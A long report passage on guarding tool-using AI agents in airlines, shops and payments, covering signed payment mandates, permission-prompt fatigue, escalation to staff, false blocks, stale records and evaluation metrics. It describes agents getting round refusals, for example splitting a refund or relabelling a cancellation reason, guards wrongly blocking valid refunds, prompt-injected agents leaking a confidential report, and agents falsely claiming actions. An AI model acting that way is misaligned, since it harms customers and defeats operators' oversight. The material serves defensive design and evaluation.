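A shopping or browsing agent spends its user's own money, so confirmation matters even more. With auto browse in Google Chrome, the user reviews a plan before the agent starts. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may then ask the user to take over for steps such as finalising a payment or accepting terms of service. It "aims to ask" for confirmation before other steps, including sending messages and submitting forms.

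According to 9to5Google, the browser compares sites with a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and requires confirmation before the agent opens any of them. Before a purchase, the agent only "will try to pause". This wording is more cautious because a fixed list works even if the model has misunderstood the task, while a pause that relies on the model recognising a purchase may not. Google lists buying something without permission among the agent's possible mistakes and tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does, including purchases.

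AARP recounts that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs while a Washington Post columnist was testing it. A later agent in ChatGPT was supposed to ask before making purchases, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. That agent is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page.

### Signed limits on a payment

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, moves the check from the agent to the shop and the payment companies. They accept a purchase only with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is taking over the work of standardising the protocol.

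If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop returns a signed copy of the order. The user sees the order and the payment on a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a trusted surface. If she approves, for example with a fingerprint, the software signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the order, a short code computed from its contents. If the agent changes the order afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the shop must reject the order. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, also requires the user's signed approval to include the shop's signed order, so neither side can later produce a different version.

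If the user will be away, she signs an open mandate, which sets limits instead of approving a finished order. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific order, and the shop and payment companies check it against those limits. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user authorises the purchase of one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop for up to $200, and the authorisation expires after an hour. The agent finds them for $199, so the purchase goes through, but it would fail at $201. The shop can also ask the user to come back and confirm, for instance when she didn't name an exact product and the shop isn't sure what she wants.

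Other limits cover which cards the agent may use, when it may pay, how often, and how much it may spend in total. A user could allow one payment a month for a year, within an overall budget. Enforcing this requires keeping a running total across purchases, much as LeanGuard keeps a record of a session.

Limits like these are state-decidable and share the weakness of all such rules. In an example from the documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to express, but none of the standard limits covers closeness to a stage. The user or her agent would have to list acceptable tickets in advance, or developers would have to define a new kind of limit. A price cap also can't be used to check whether the agent got a good deal.

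The protocol relies on the agent not to make several purchases with the same open mandate, and it probably shouldn't. The specification forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but it also warns that the agent is a potential attacker. A careful payment company would therefore keep its own record of used mandates.

The signature does not always come from the user's own key. In one version of the scheme, the company that provides the agent signs for the user, and the shop trusts a list of such companies. The proof of consent is then only as reliable as that company's approval screen. The documentation could also confuse developers, because it defines the payment limit in whole cents but one sample gives the maximum as 100.50, evidently meaning dollars.

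### How carefully people read prompts

A validly signed approval gives little protection if the person didn't read what they were approving. The best recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

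In a more telling experiment described in the same post, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

An automated reviewer, which Anthropic sells as part of the product, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The post uses this result to justify letting the reviewer replace most prompts, so the company had an interest in it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than people about to spend their own money. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer blocks harmless ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection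 Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous instructions.

Still, the finding about long sessions fits with other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, since the alternative could be hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't see what the script will do.

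*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts in ChatGPT Actions and in Manus, a general-purpose agent, that gave no context when asking whether to allow an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and five commercial agents, found that users often had to choose between answering many prompts and letting a language model approve actions for them, with little or no control over how it did so.

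People seem to pay more attention to bigger questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, although they may often just want a different approach. For an airline, this suggests asking once about the complete change instead of before every tool call. The agent could show a summary listing each change with its price. If the customer approves, the guard could allow each listed call once and nothing else.

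### When to bring in staff

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to ask people fewer questions. Software first blocks whatever the rules forbid outright, then allows low-risk actions, and sends only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. For example, an airline might let its agent change a meal preference freely but have it ask a supervisor about an unusually large refund.

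Agents also need a way to appeal refused calls to a person. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the agent had none, so a customer with a valid request blocked by a faulty rule could not get it approved. But passing on every refusal would take up a lot of staff time. The guard refused a call in 24 of Qwen3-235B's 100 airline conversations, and many of those calls were for plainly ineligible cancellations, so staff would have spent most of that time repeating the refusal.

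It would be better to involve staff when the customer disputes the records or relies on something the records don't contain. In the case of the customer who said a colleague had promised a cancellation, for example, a member of staff could ask that colleague.

Repeated refusals are another useful sign that a person should step in. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-35B real tools for the purchasing project, the guard refused calls in 29 turns, and the agent tried again in 22 of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking its user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A customer-service agent could use a similar limit to decide when to transfer the conversation to a person.

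The person's answer also has to make clear what the agent may not do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for another route after a user denies permission. This helps if the user objected only to the method, but not if the user objected to the goal. If a supervisor rejects a $300 refund, the agent might offer a $300 voucher instead. To block the voucher too, the guard would need a record that the supervisor had refused any compensation for this complaint.

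Staff can get tired of prompts, as users do, and they may be reading a summary written by an agent that the customer has already persuaded. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. The request should therefore include the exact call, the rule that stopped it and the booking record taken directly from the database. A reviewer who sees only "customer qualifies for an exception, approve?" has little chance of catching the mistake.

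## What goes wrong in guarded agents

A guard can cause some failures and cannot prevent others. Many of the failures it cannot prevent also occur in unguarded agents, so a company that adds a guard should know which of its problems are new.

### Refusing what the customer is entitled to

Suppose a customer bought her ticket 20 hours ago and is eligible to cancel it, but a faulty rule blocks the tool call. The agent tells her that the airline's policy doesn't allow the cancellation. She would hear much the same thing if she were ineligible, so unless she knows the policy, she will probably accept the answer and lose the fare. An unguarded agent can also misread the policy and refuse her, but a faulty rule in code will refuse every customer in her position.

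*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured false blocks in a simulated shop, where six models handled requests that the policy allowed. With a guard that used a language model to read the conversation, 101 of 1,242 conversations (8 percent) ended without the guard ever approving a call it should have allowed. In one case, the guard blocked an already approved refund three times, and the shop never paid it. The rule-based guard had no such cases.

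This is the opposite of the airline comparison, in which ToolGuard's generated code made two of three agents worse. But the shop used different rules, which the researchers wrote for its policy. These rules checked only the call, the database and earlier lookups, so they could also miss violations evident only in the conversation.

Developers train agents to complete tasks, so after a refusal an agent may use the stated reason to find a call that will pass. If the guard refuses a $300 refund because it exceeds a $200 limit, the agent should tell the customer or ask a supervisor, but it could instead request $200 and then another $100. If a cancellation tool requires a reason, the agent could change "change of plans" to "illness" because the insurance covers illness. There seems to be no published count of how often agents do this, although Sankar and colleagues found that they often repeat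 a refused call unchanged.

The wording of a refusal affects how often agents try again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four small models on tasks such as restarting a server job or granting someone access. In every case the situation had changed and no retry was safe. When told only that the record had a new version, and given a possibly outdated copy, the models tried again 48.2 percent of the time. Giving them the current record reduced this to 26.6 percent, also telling them that a precondition had failed reduced it to 5.2 percent, and naming the exact condition reduced it to 1.6 percent. No customer was pressing these models for a different answer, so a service agent might retry more often.

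A better defence against altered arguments is to take the facts from somewhere the agent can't change. For example, a guard can add up refunds from the payment records, and it can require the customer to approve any call that differs from the one she confirmed. Requiring approval can also cause false blocks. Yu and colleagues describe a confirmed booking that failed because of a formatting error. The guard blocked the retry, and the customer ended up with a human agent. They also note that a silent retry can differ from what the customer approved. A sensible compromise would be to have code compare the two calls and allow the retry if only the formatting differs.

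### Calls the agent never makes

Suppose an airline cancels a flight and owes the customer a refund, but the agent just apologises and ends the conversation. A guard can't force the agent to make a tool call, so the customer gets no more help from a guarded agent than from an unguarded one.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios, 118 of which involved customer service, and found that missing calls were the most common type of failure for all six. They made up 52 to 57 percent of the failures of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, and 46 to 48 percent of those of Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest score. Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to leave calls out, while weaker ones tend to choose the wrong tool or repeat themselves. Their figures support this only loosely, because GPT-OSS-120B was one of the lowest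 scorers but had a larger share of missing calls than Claude Opus 4.5.

A guard could prevent some of these failures, because the category includes skipped checks as well as actions the agent never attempted. In one of the benchmark's examples, an agent creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. A guard could refuse to create the event until the agent had checked. The published figures don't separate such cases from those in which the agent stopped.

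Naik and colleagues also tested a guardrail in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each proposed call for faulty arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary work. With Opus 4.5 as the agent, 30 of the 151 scenarios that had failed without the guardrail succeeded with it (19.9 percent), while 2 of the 429 that had succeeded without it failed (0.5 percent). Results vary by chance between runs, but if chance explained most of the 30 new successes, more than 2 scenarios would have changed from success to failure. The guardrail therefore probably caused most of the new successes.

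These results call for caution, however. Sonnet 4.5 ran the guardrail, generated the scenarios and judged the results. Seven of the paper's eight authors work for Vectara, which sells a platform for building agents. The detailed result comes from one model on one software framework. The guardrail also runs only when the agent proposes a call, so it can catch an agent that skips a step before acting but not one that gives up without proposing a call.

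One response is to treat giving up as an action that needs a check. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which does this for the simulated phone company in τ²-bench. Before the agent transfers a customer to a human or tells her that nothing more can be done, a second model identifies the problem and goes through a checklist of repairs for it. If a required step is still open, the software discards the agent's message and requests another, listing the open steps. A step counts as settled only if somebody has tried it, verified it or ruled it out. For instance, if nobody has asked whether the customer is abroad, the agent can't just assume she is at home and give up.

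JevAct also checks write calls. With both checks, the share of phone-company tasks that agents completed in all three attempts rose for all eight models, by 16.9 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, rose from 74.6 to 82.5 percent. But the results depended on which model played the customer. These gains came with GPT-4.1; with GPT-OSS-120B, the change was −1.8 points (95 percent interval −7.9 to +4.4). The full gain may therefore not occur with real customers.

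For the airline, JevAct's developers turned off the check on giving up because it rejected 26 percent of transfers in conversations that had otherwise gone well. They also let the agent's next proposal through unchecked after one rejection of an attempt to give up, or two of a write call. This prevents endless rejections but, as with PolicyGuide, leaves the agent only partly guarded.

Even when a guard blocks an attacker's call, the user's task can still fail. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) asked an agent using a Qwen model to email the public part of a confidential report. Without attacks, it did this every time. When planted instructions told it to send the raw report, the unguarded agent did so in 15 of 20 runs, and a guard reduced this to zero. With or without the guard, the agent completed the user's task in only 5 of the 20 attacked runs.

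### The right booking and the wrong flight

A customer asks to move to the Tuesday morning flight and pay with her credit card, but the agent books her on the evening flight or charges another card saved in her profile. The call breaks no rule about who may change what, because she owns the booking, the fare allows changes, and both cards are hers. An unguarded agent makes this mistake just as easily. Such errors help explain why a guard made no clear difference to the smaller Qwen model on the airline tasks.

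JevAct's developers labelled 260 write calls from their development runs and found that 101 were wrong. Of those, 42 broke none of the conditions that JevAct checks. *Think Before You Act* says this is because the conditions express the company's policy and not the customer's request. That can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions for generating the conditions did ask whether each value in the call was what the customer wanted, and distinguished an option she had explicitly chosen from one she had accepted after the agent proposed it. A model then had to turn these instructions into yes-or-no questions about a conversation. JevAct's developers dropped 17 of the 86 airline questions because the judging model reported violations too often.

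Comparing the tool call with the user's request is still the right idea. In a separate test without a company policy, JevAct checked before each change whether the user had requested it or an error message required it. Another check looked for error messages that the agent had left unresolved. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose for all nine models, by 0.1 to 9.6 points, but the share completed at least once fell for five of them. The checks seem to have made the agents more consistent without clearly increasing the number of tasks they could complete.

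For a flight change, the customer knows best which flight she wanted, and a confirmation built from the tool call's actual arguments would show her the evening departure and the wrong card.

### Steps that pass one at a time

A guard that considers each call separately can't enforce a policy that limits a total. If a shop lets its agent refund up to $100 without approval, the agent can return $270 in three payments of $90. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Compositional Policy Violations*, in which a purchasing agent with limits of $100 per purchase and $250 per day makes three $90 purchases. They call this a cumulative sum violation. It can happen without anyone intending it, because each purchase might be reasonable on its own.

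In a failure called threshold laundering, a check on the total runs too early. An insurer requires a manager to review any applicant with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so the application passes. A later document adds $75,000, and nothing checks the new total of $285,000. An airline's agent could make the same mistake by checking a compensation claim against a limit and then adding a hotel bill.

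Authority creep happens when an agent ends up making a decision that was reserved for someone else. The insurer sends any application with three or more serious problems to a human. One application starts with four, but separate steps correct an address, remove a duplicate claim and classify a difference in floor area as minor. That leaves one problem, so no human reviews the application. In a shop, an agent that explains away the warning signs on a refund one by one could end up making the fraud team's decision.

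In context collapse, repeated summarising removes information. The insurer's file begins with five facts that matter, and the reviewer receives one. A loss "under investigation" becomes just a loss. A shop's staff might read that an item arrived damaged, when the customer had written that it was the third replacement to arrive damaged. Kurady and colleagues cite a study of financial summaries in which facts that give context fell from 25 percent of the source to 9 percent after one round of compression.

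The cited work doesn't report how often any of these violations happens, and its worked examples are illustrations, not recorded incidents. An unguarded agent would be open to all four violations. A guarded agent carries the added risk that its operator wrongly believes the limit is being enforced.

Their proposed detector would keep a complete record of each case and recalculate the important figures from the original documents before the final decision. They haven't built it, so there are no test results, but one can still work through their own examples and judge whether the detector would catch each one.

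It should catch the purchases and the late insurance claim, because adding up known amounts is simple arithmetic. Guards that keep a record across calls can already enforce this kind of limit. LeanGuard could use its session history to allow only one refund per order, and the Agent Payments Protocol includes a running budget. The sum will be too low if one customer uses two accounts that nobody has linked, as Kurady and colleagues acknowledge.

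Authority creep is much harder to detect. If the detector counts all four original problems, it will send the case to a human even when some of them were mistakes in the data. If it doesn't, something has to decide which removals were justified. Kurady and colleagues say correcting an error with only one right answer isn't a violation. By that standard, the corrected address and the duplicate claim probably shouldn't count. That would leave two problems, below the threshold of three, so the insurer's rule might not have been broken. Kurady and colleagues suggest the detector could rely on a separate interpreter for such questions, but they warn that if both are language models, the interpreter may repeat the original judgement.

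To catch context collapse, the detector would have to make the decision again from the original file. Kurady and colleagues concede that this costs nearly as much as making the decision without automation. A shop could get part of the benefit by attaching the customer's messages to every case sent to staff.

### Promises made without a call

An agent can do harm without using any tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow such claims after travel, and it refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the man about C$650 in damages plus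 interest and fees.

The decision doesn't explain how the chatbot worked, so it isn't evidence about language models specifically. But no guard on tool calls would have helped, because the chatbot didn't change any records. A guard could even make the outcome more frustrating. If an agent promised the refund and then tried to issue it, the guard would correctly block it, and the customer would have been promised a refund that the company's own software then stopped.

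Published measurements of false promises are hard to find, but Naik and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often an agent acts correctly but replies incorrectly. They scored tool calls and replies separately, and an agent passed a scenario only if both were right. Opus 4.5 made the right calls in 85 to 88.5 percent of the customer-service scenarios, depending on the software framework, but passed only 78.5 to 83 percent. In about 6 percent of scenarios, the calls were right but the reply was wrong. These incorrect replies include omissions and misreported data as well as any false promises.

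Software can fairly easily check whether an agent has falsely claimed to have taken an action. If the agent writes that a refund is on its way, the log should contain a successful refund call. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes a testing tool for developers that looks for wording associated with such claims, and for invented identifiers and quantities. The tool runs on recorded conversations during development, so it can find a recurring fault before release but doesn't stop a false message from reaching a customer. Because it looks for specified patterns of words, it can easily miss a claim that is phrased differently.

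The Air Canada answer would have been harder to catch because it was a statement about policy, not about an action. Whether or not the agent is guarded, the company would need to compare each answer with the policy, or have the agent quote an approved passage when a customer asks about their rights.

### Records that change after the check

Suppose a customer asks to cancel an order. The guard checks that the order hasn't shipped and allows the call, but the warehouse dispatches the parcel just before the cancellation goes through. The guard's check was correct, but the record it used was out of date by the time the call ran.

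Zheng and colleagues studied this problem by running their server-maintenance tasks on a real database and having another program change the record after the agent read it but before the agent wrote to it. They compared several ways of making the write safe. A version check lets the write run only if the record hasn't changed in any way since the agent read it. A condition check tests only the facts that matter, as part of the write, for example "cancel this order if it has not shipped".

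| Forced changes to the record | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition checked within the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The second row is the worrying one for guarded agents, since most guards check a call and then let the tool run as a separate step. When the record changed between the two steps, the check was useless. But the gap is usually very short, and with more natural timing, writes after a separate check were unsafe at most 0.2 percent of the time. Writes with no check were unsafe in up to 66 percent of attempts in the busiest conditions. Unguarded agents have the bigger problem because they may act on a lookup from several minutes earlier. A guard that only reads the conversation may do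 the same, since it relies on the same old lookup.

A version check is a poor substitute for a condition check in a busy shop, because adding a note to an order would block its cancellation. The source of the version number also matters. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the models' requests using the number the model wrote in its request, instead of one recorded by the software, 4.9 percent of the writes were unsafe. Models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and occasionally it happened to match the changed record.

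Checking conditions within the write protects only against problems that someone thought to include. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers outside the stated conditions, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and all five got past the condition check. The version check stopped three of them. These were scripted tests of infrastructure tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about shops, but the same remedy applies, and the final check on whether an order has shipped belongs inside the cancellation function.

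### Rules that change

A guard must be updated when the company's policy changes. If an airline extends its cancellation window from 24 to 48 hours, an unguarded agent can follow the new rule as soon as somebody edits the prompt. A guard with the old limit in its code will keep blocking valid cancellations until somebody updates the code too. Regenerating the rules can also introduce new mistakes, as it did with the τ²-bench airline policy.

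Making a policy more generous can cause a guard to refuse changes it used to allow. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues studied permissions that an agent uses up. An airline might allow one free change to the return flight and one to the outbound flight, with a guard that checks these permissions in that order. The airline then widens the first permission to cover either flight. A customer who changes her outbound flight now uses up the wider permission, because the guard checks it first. If she then tries to change her return flight, the guard refuses, because the remaining permission covers only the outbound flight. Before the revision, she could have made both changes.

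In their version, an agent has to delete two files. The equivalent revision broke two of six legitimate workflows, those that deleted the files in a particular order as separate calls or in one batch. Ordinary testing missed this because each deletion was still allowed on its own and a test run in the opposite order succeeded. The revision also let the agent delete one file twice, which the task did not permit.

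The permission system Agenra tries to prove that every sequence of calls possible under the old permissions remains possible under the new ones. Its developers tested it on 51 revisions, and it approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The developers wrote these revisions, so the perfect score doesn't show how Agenra would do on the changes companies actually make. It also approved one real change, in which an app-building service raised its quota of free messages from five to ten.

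A proof that an agent can still complete its old workflows doesn't show that it can't take forbidden actions. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues raised the number of emails an agent could send, the agent could still complete every old workflow, but it could now also send a confidential report's summary twice. A company needs a separate test for forbidden actions.

Many airline rules, such as limits on a ticket's age, can't fail in this way because checking them doesn't use anything up. The problem arises with allowances, such as one goodwill voucher per customer or a monthly budget for refunds. An airline that doesn't want to adopt a new permission language could replay old conversations under the revised rules, trying the requests in different orders. It should also review the guard's refusals after each change, because customers who are wrongly refused may not know they have grounds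 to complain.

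## How evaluation differs for guarded and unguarded agents

A company can test an unguarded agent as a single unit. It runs the agent on a set of tasks, compares the final records with the correct ones, and repeats each task to measure the agent's reliability with pass^k. A guarded agent can get the same score for different reasons. If it fails to cancel an eligible ticket, the model may never have proposed the cancellation, or the guard may have blocked it, and these faults need different repairs. If it correctly leaves an ineligible ticket alone, the model may have refused without the guard's help.

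The company therefore also needs to test how often the guard's verdicts are right and how the whole system compares with the same agent without the guard.

### How often a verdict is right

Recall is the share of policy-breaking calls that the guard stops, and the rest are missed violations. The false-block rate is the share of permitted calls that the guard stops. Precision is the share of stopped calls that broke the policy.

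Precision depends on how common violations are. If *v* is the share of calls that break policy, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-block rate, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,v}{r\,v + f\,(1-v)}$$

Suppose an airline's agent makes 1,000,000 write calls, 1 percent of which break the policy. Its guard has a recall of 95 percent and a false-block rate of 5 percent.

| | Breaks policy | Permitted | Total |
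|---|---|---|---|
| Guard stops the call | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Guard allows the call | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 stopped calls were violations, a precision of 16 percent. Most of the stopped calls were permitted, even though both error rates sound low, because permitted calls outnumber violations 99 to 1. For most blocks to be right, the false-block rate would have to fall below 1 percent.

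Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain many forbidden requests. In τ²-bench's airline domain, 24 of the 50 tasks require a refusal. If the same share of calls, 48 percent, broke the policy, the same guard would have a precision of 95 percent. A company can cautiously reuse the recall and false-block rate from a test, but it has to recalculate precision with its own violation rate.

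Not every false block costs the customer her fare. Sometimes the agent only asks her to confirm again, and she loses a few seconds.

A guard's recall is hard to measure with a good agent because the agent attempts few violations. In the PolicyGuard experiments by Kang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed only four write calls across 96 conversations in which it should have refused. PolicyGuard stopped three of them, so its recall was 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 95 percent. A useful estimate requires testing the guard separately on a large set of prepared violations.

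### Identical calls with different answers

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each risky run of a business agent with a benign run that ends with the same action. In one pair, the agent sends a copy of a customer's order notification to the verified contact on the order in the benign run, and to somebody else in the risky run. Both runs end with `send_notification`, so a guard has to work out from the earlier steps and the records where the message is going.

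The benchmark has 100 such pairs. In some, the risk depends on the destination, as above, or on whether anyone gave a required approval. In others, facts that are harmless separately become sensitive together, or the agent has drifted from what the user asked for. The benchmark also has 54 risky runs without twins, in which the danger is visible in the action itself or in a single step.

The main measure is residual risk, the share of risky runs in which a violation remains after the guard has acted. For a guard that can only block, this is 1 minus recall. The other measure is false blocks, in which the guard stops a risky run's benign twin. Both twins end in the same action, so a guard that looks only at that action has to treat them alike and can't do well on both measures.

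An AI auditor that received only the final action flagged 9 of the 100 risky runs. When it also received the earlier steps and the relevant records, it flagged 96 and correctly passed 94 percent of the benign runs paired with them. If only 1 percent of real actions broke the rules, about 14 percent of its flags would be right. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, it flagged 97 percent of the risky runs but passed only 82 percent of the benign ones, so about 5 percent of its flags would be right at the same violation rate.

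Cong and colleagues then measured how much risk various guards left behind:

| Guard | Runs with a harmful outcome | Residual risk, short tasks with visible danger | Residual risk, danger visible in the action | Residual risk, danger depends on earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keyword filter | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
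| Rules for each step | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Rules for the steps so far | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Model judging the action | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the whole run | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

The rules for each step look good in the second column and useless in the last, partly because a harmful outcome counts only once it has happened. A draft advertisement that contains confidential prices but has not gone out yet counts as residual risk instead. The rules that read the earlier steps did little better, so a guard also needs a way to work out what those steps imply, such as whether an approval is still missing.

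The gap between 9 and 96 is this large partly because the researchers chose cases in which the final action reveals nothing. It doesn't show how common such cases are in a real shop. Weighted by the number of cases, the three residual-risk figures for the step rules average 0.79, but the paper gives 0.59, so its separate figures are safer to use than its overall averages.

### Scoring the whole system

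Even when a guard's verdicts are accurate, the system can perform badly, for instance if the agent gives up whenever the guard refuses a call. The final state of the records is therefore still the main test, but tasks that require a refusal need to be scored separately from tasks that require an action.

An agent that refuses every request would leave the database correct every time in the 24 airline tasks that require a refusal, for a pass^4 of 0.48. Unguarded GPT 5.4 scored 0.46 on the airline tasks. In the shop, where only 7 of 114 tasks require a refusal, the agent that refuses everything would score 0.06. A guard can therefore raise a combined score just by blocking more of everything, and the size of the rise depends on the mix of tasks.

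Some tasks are hard to classify as refusal-required or action-required. Of the phone company's 114 tasks, the PolicyGuard paper lists 88 as refusal-required and 26 as action-required, while the PolicyGuide paper, by the same team, lists 43 and 71. The counts probably differ because customers make many of the repairs on their own phones, so a task can require a successful repair without any write by the agent. Both papers report the same overall scores, but the labels change the breakdown. Under the PolicyGuard paper's labels, the guard gains one refusal-required task and loses none of either type, while under the PolicyGuide paper's labels, it gains two refusal-required tasks and loses one of only three action-required tasks that the unguarded agent had reliably completed.

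Turns, delay and cost belong in the score because customers notice them and the company pays for them. They have to be measured over whole conversations. When Kang and colleagues ran 200 airline conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the total cost was $58.76 with ToolGuard, $50.26 with PolicyGuard and $47.07 without a guard. ToolGuard's checks are ordinary code and cost almost nothing to run, but its refusals made conversations longer, which probably explains why it cost more overall than PolicyGuard, whose checks are more expensive. With GPT 5.4, ToolGuard cost less than PolicyGuard.

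Transcripts don't show all of a guard's work. Kang and colleagues estimate from ToolGuard's code that it makes 7 to 10 lookups of its own in a typical action-required conversation, all of which the airline's database has to handle. PolicyGuard makes none, but it deletes the agent's blocked message from the transcript, while ToolGuard leaves it in. Counting only the messages in the transcript would have made PolicyGuard look quicker than it was, so the researchers counted every block as one message for both guards.

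### What changed because of the guard

To isolate the guard's effect, researchers use paired runs. They give the same tasks to the same agent with and without the guard, keep the simulated customer the same, and compare the results task by task. Tasks that both versions pass, or both fail, give no information about which is better. If the guarded agent alone passes *a* tasks and the unguarded agent alone passes *b*, a standard test statistic is:

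$$Z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

PolicyGuard's figures of 20 and 5 on the airline tasks give Z = 15/5 = 3, which corresponds to the p-value of 0.003.

Paired conversations can diverge before the guard does anything, because a model's output is partly random. When Zhang and colleagues tested their compiled airline rules on Qwen3-235B, there were ten pairs in which the attempt without the guard succeeded and the attempt with it failed. In six of the ten, the guard had refused nothing, so it could have caused at most four of the failures. On tasks that required a refusal, the smaller Qwen3.6-35B made unwanted changes in 6 of 96 conversations without the guard and 8 of 96 with it. That difference is also probably due to chance.

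Replaying saved conversations takes fewer resources than running a live test. The researcher runs an unguarded agent, then passes each of its write calls through the guard, along with the records as they stood at the time. This gives the agent's attempt rate, the share of conversations in which the guard would have blocked at least one call. Zhang and colleagues decided in advance to run a live test only if this rate was at least 15 percent, so they did not run one for Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate was 3 percent.

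They also replayed 200 conversations with GPT-4.1 mini that the benchmark's developers had published. The rules would have stopped a call in 48 of them, and 44 of those contained a write that wasn't in the reference solution, the sequence of actions the benchmark treats as correct. On the refusal-required tasks, the rules would have caught 21 of the 29 conversations with an unwanted change and stopped nothing in the other 51.

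Replaying a saved conversation through a guard can show whether the agent made calls that the guard would block, but not what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have asked for the missing confirmation and finished the job, tried a different forbidden action, or given up. The later calls in the saved conversation may not match what it would have done, because the agent made them after the first bad call went through. Live runs are therefore needed to measure whether blocking these calls helps the customer.

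Measuring false blocks requires a different replay, in which the guard checks each write in the reference solutions. If the solutions are correct, every refusal is a false block. The airline rules refused none of 49 such writes, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate. If those writes were a random sample, a false-block rate as high as about 6 percent could still plausibly have produced no refusals. In the example of a million calls, that rate would block more than 50,000 permitted calls.

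The writes also have to run in the right order. In airline task 32, the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy booking and then changes its flights. A live agent tried to change the flights first. The guard correctly refused the call, even though it appears in the reference solution, because the policy doesn't allow flight changes while the ticket is still basic economy.

### When the answer key is wrong

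In an older version of the airline tasks, the guard refused 1 of the 55 writes in the reference solutions. The refusal was correct, because the reference solution to task 7 broke the airline's policy by cancelling a reservation that met none of the conditions for cancelling. Zhang and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues documented and corrected this error in τ²-bench-verified, a revised task set from Amazon. The live experiments use a task set with a different solution to task 7, which upgrades the reservation to business class before cancelling it, and the guard allows this.

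If a benchmark task mistakenly requires breaking the policy, an unguarded agent can pass it, but an agent with a working guard can't. One such error in a set of 50 tasks lowers the guarded agent's score by two percentage points, which is about as large as several of the differences between guards in published comparisons.

Changing the guard to match the answer key can be worse. When Zhang and colleagues audited the airline rules, they found three more conflicts with the older solutions. One was harmless, since it only concerned whether LaGuardia and JFK count as the same destination. The other two solutions cancelled bookings that passengers had already partly flown. The researchers followed the policy for task 7, but for these two they followed the answer key and removed the rule against such cancellations, so their guard now allows something the airline's policy forbids. The original rule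 would have blocked none of the 49 reference writes in the newer task set, which suggests that the rule was right and the older solutions were wrong.

When the guard blocks a reference write, evaluators should check the policy before counting it as a false block. If they correct any tasks, they should rerun both agents on the new set, because comparing a guarded agent on the new tasks with an unguarded one on the old tasks would mix the effect of the guard with the effect of the corrections.

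### Near misses

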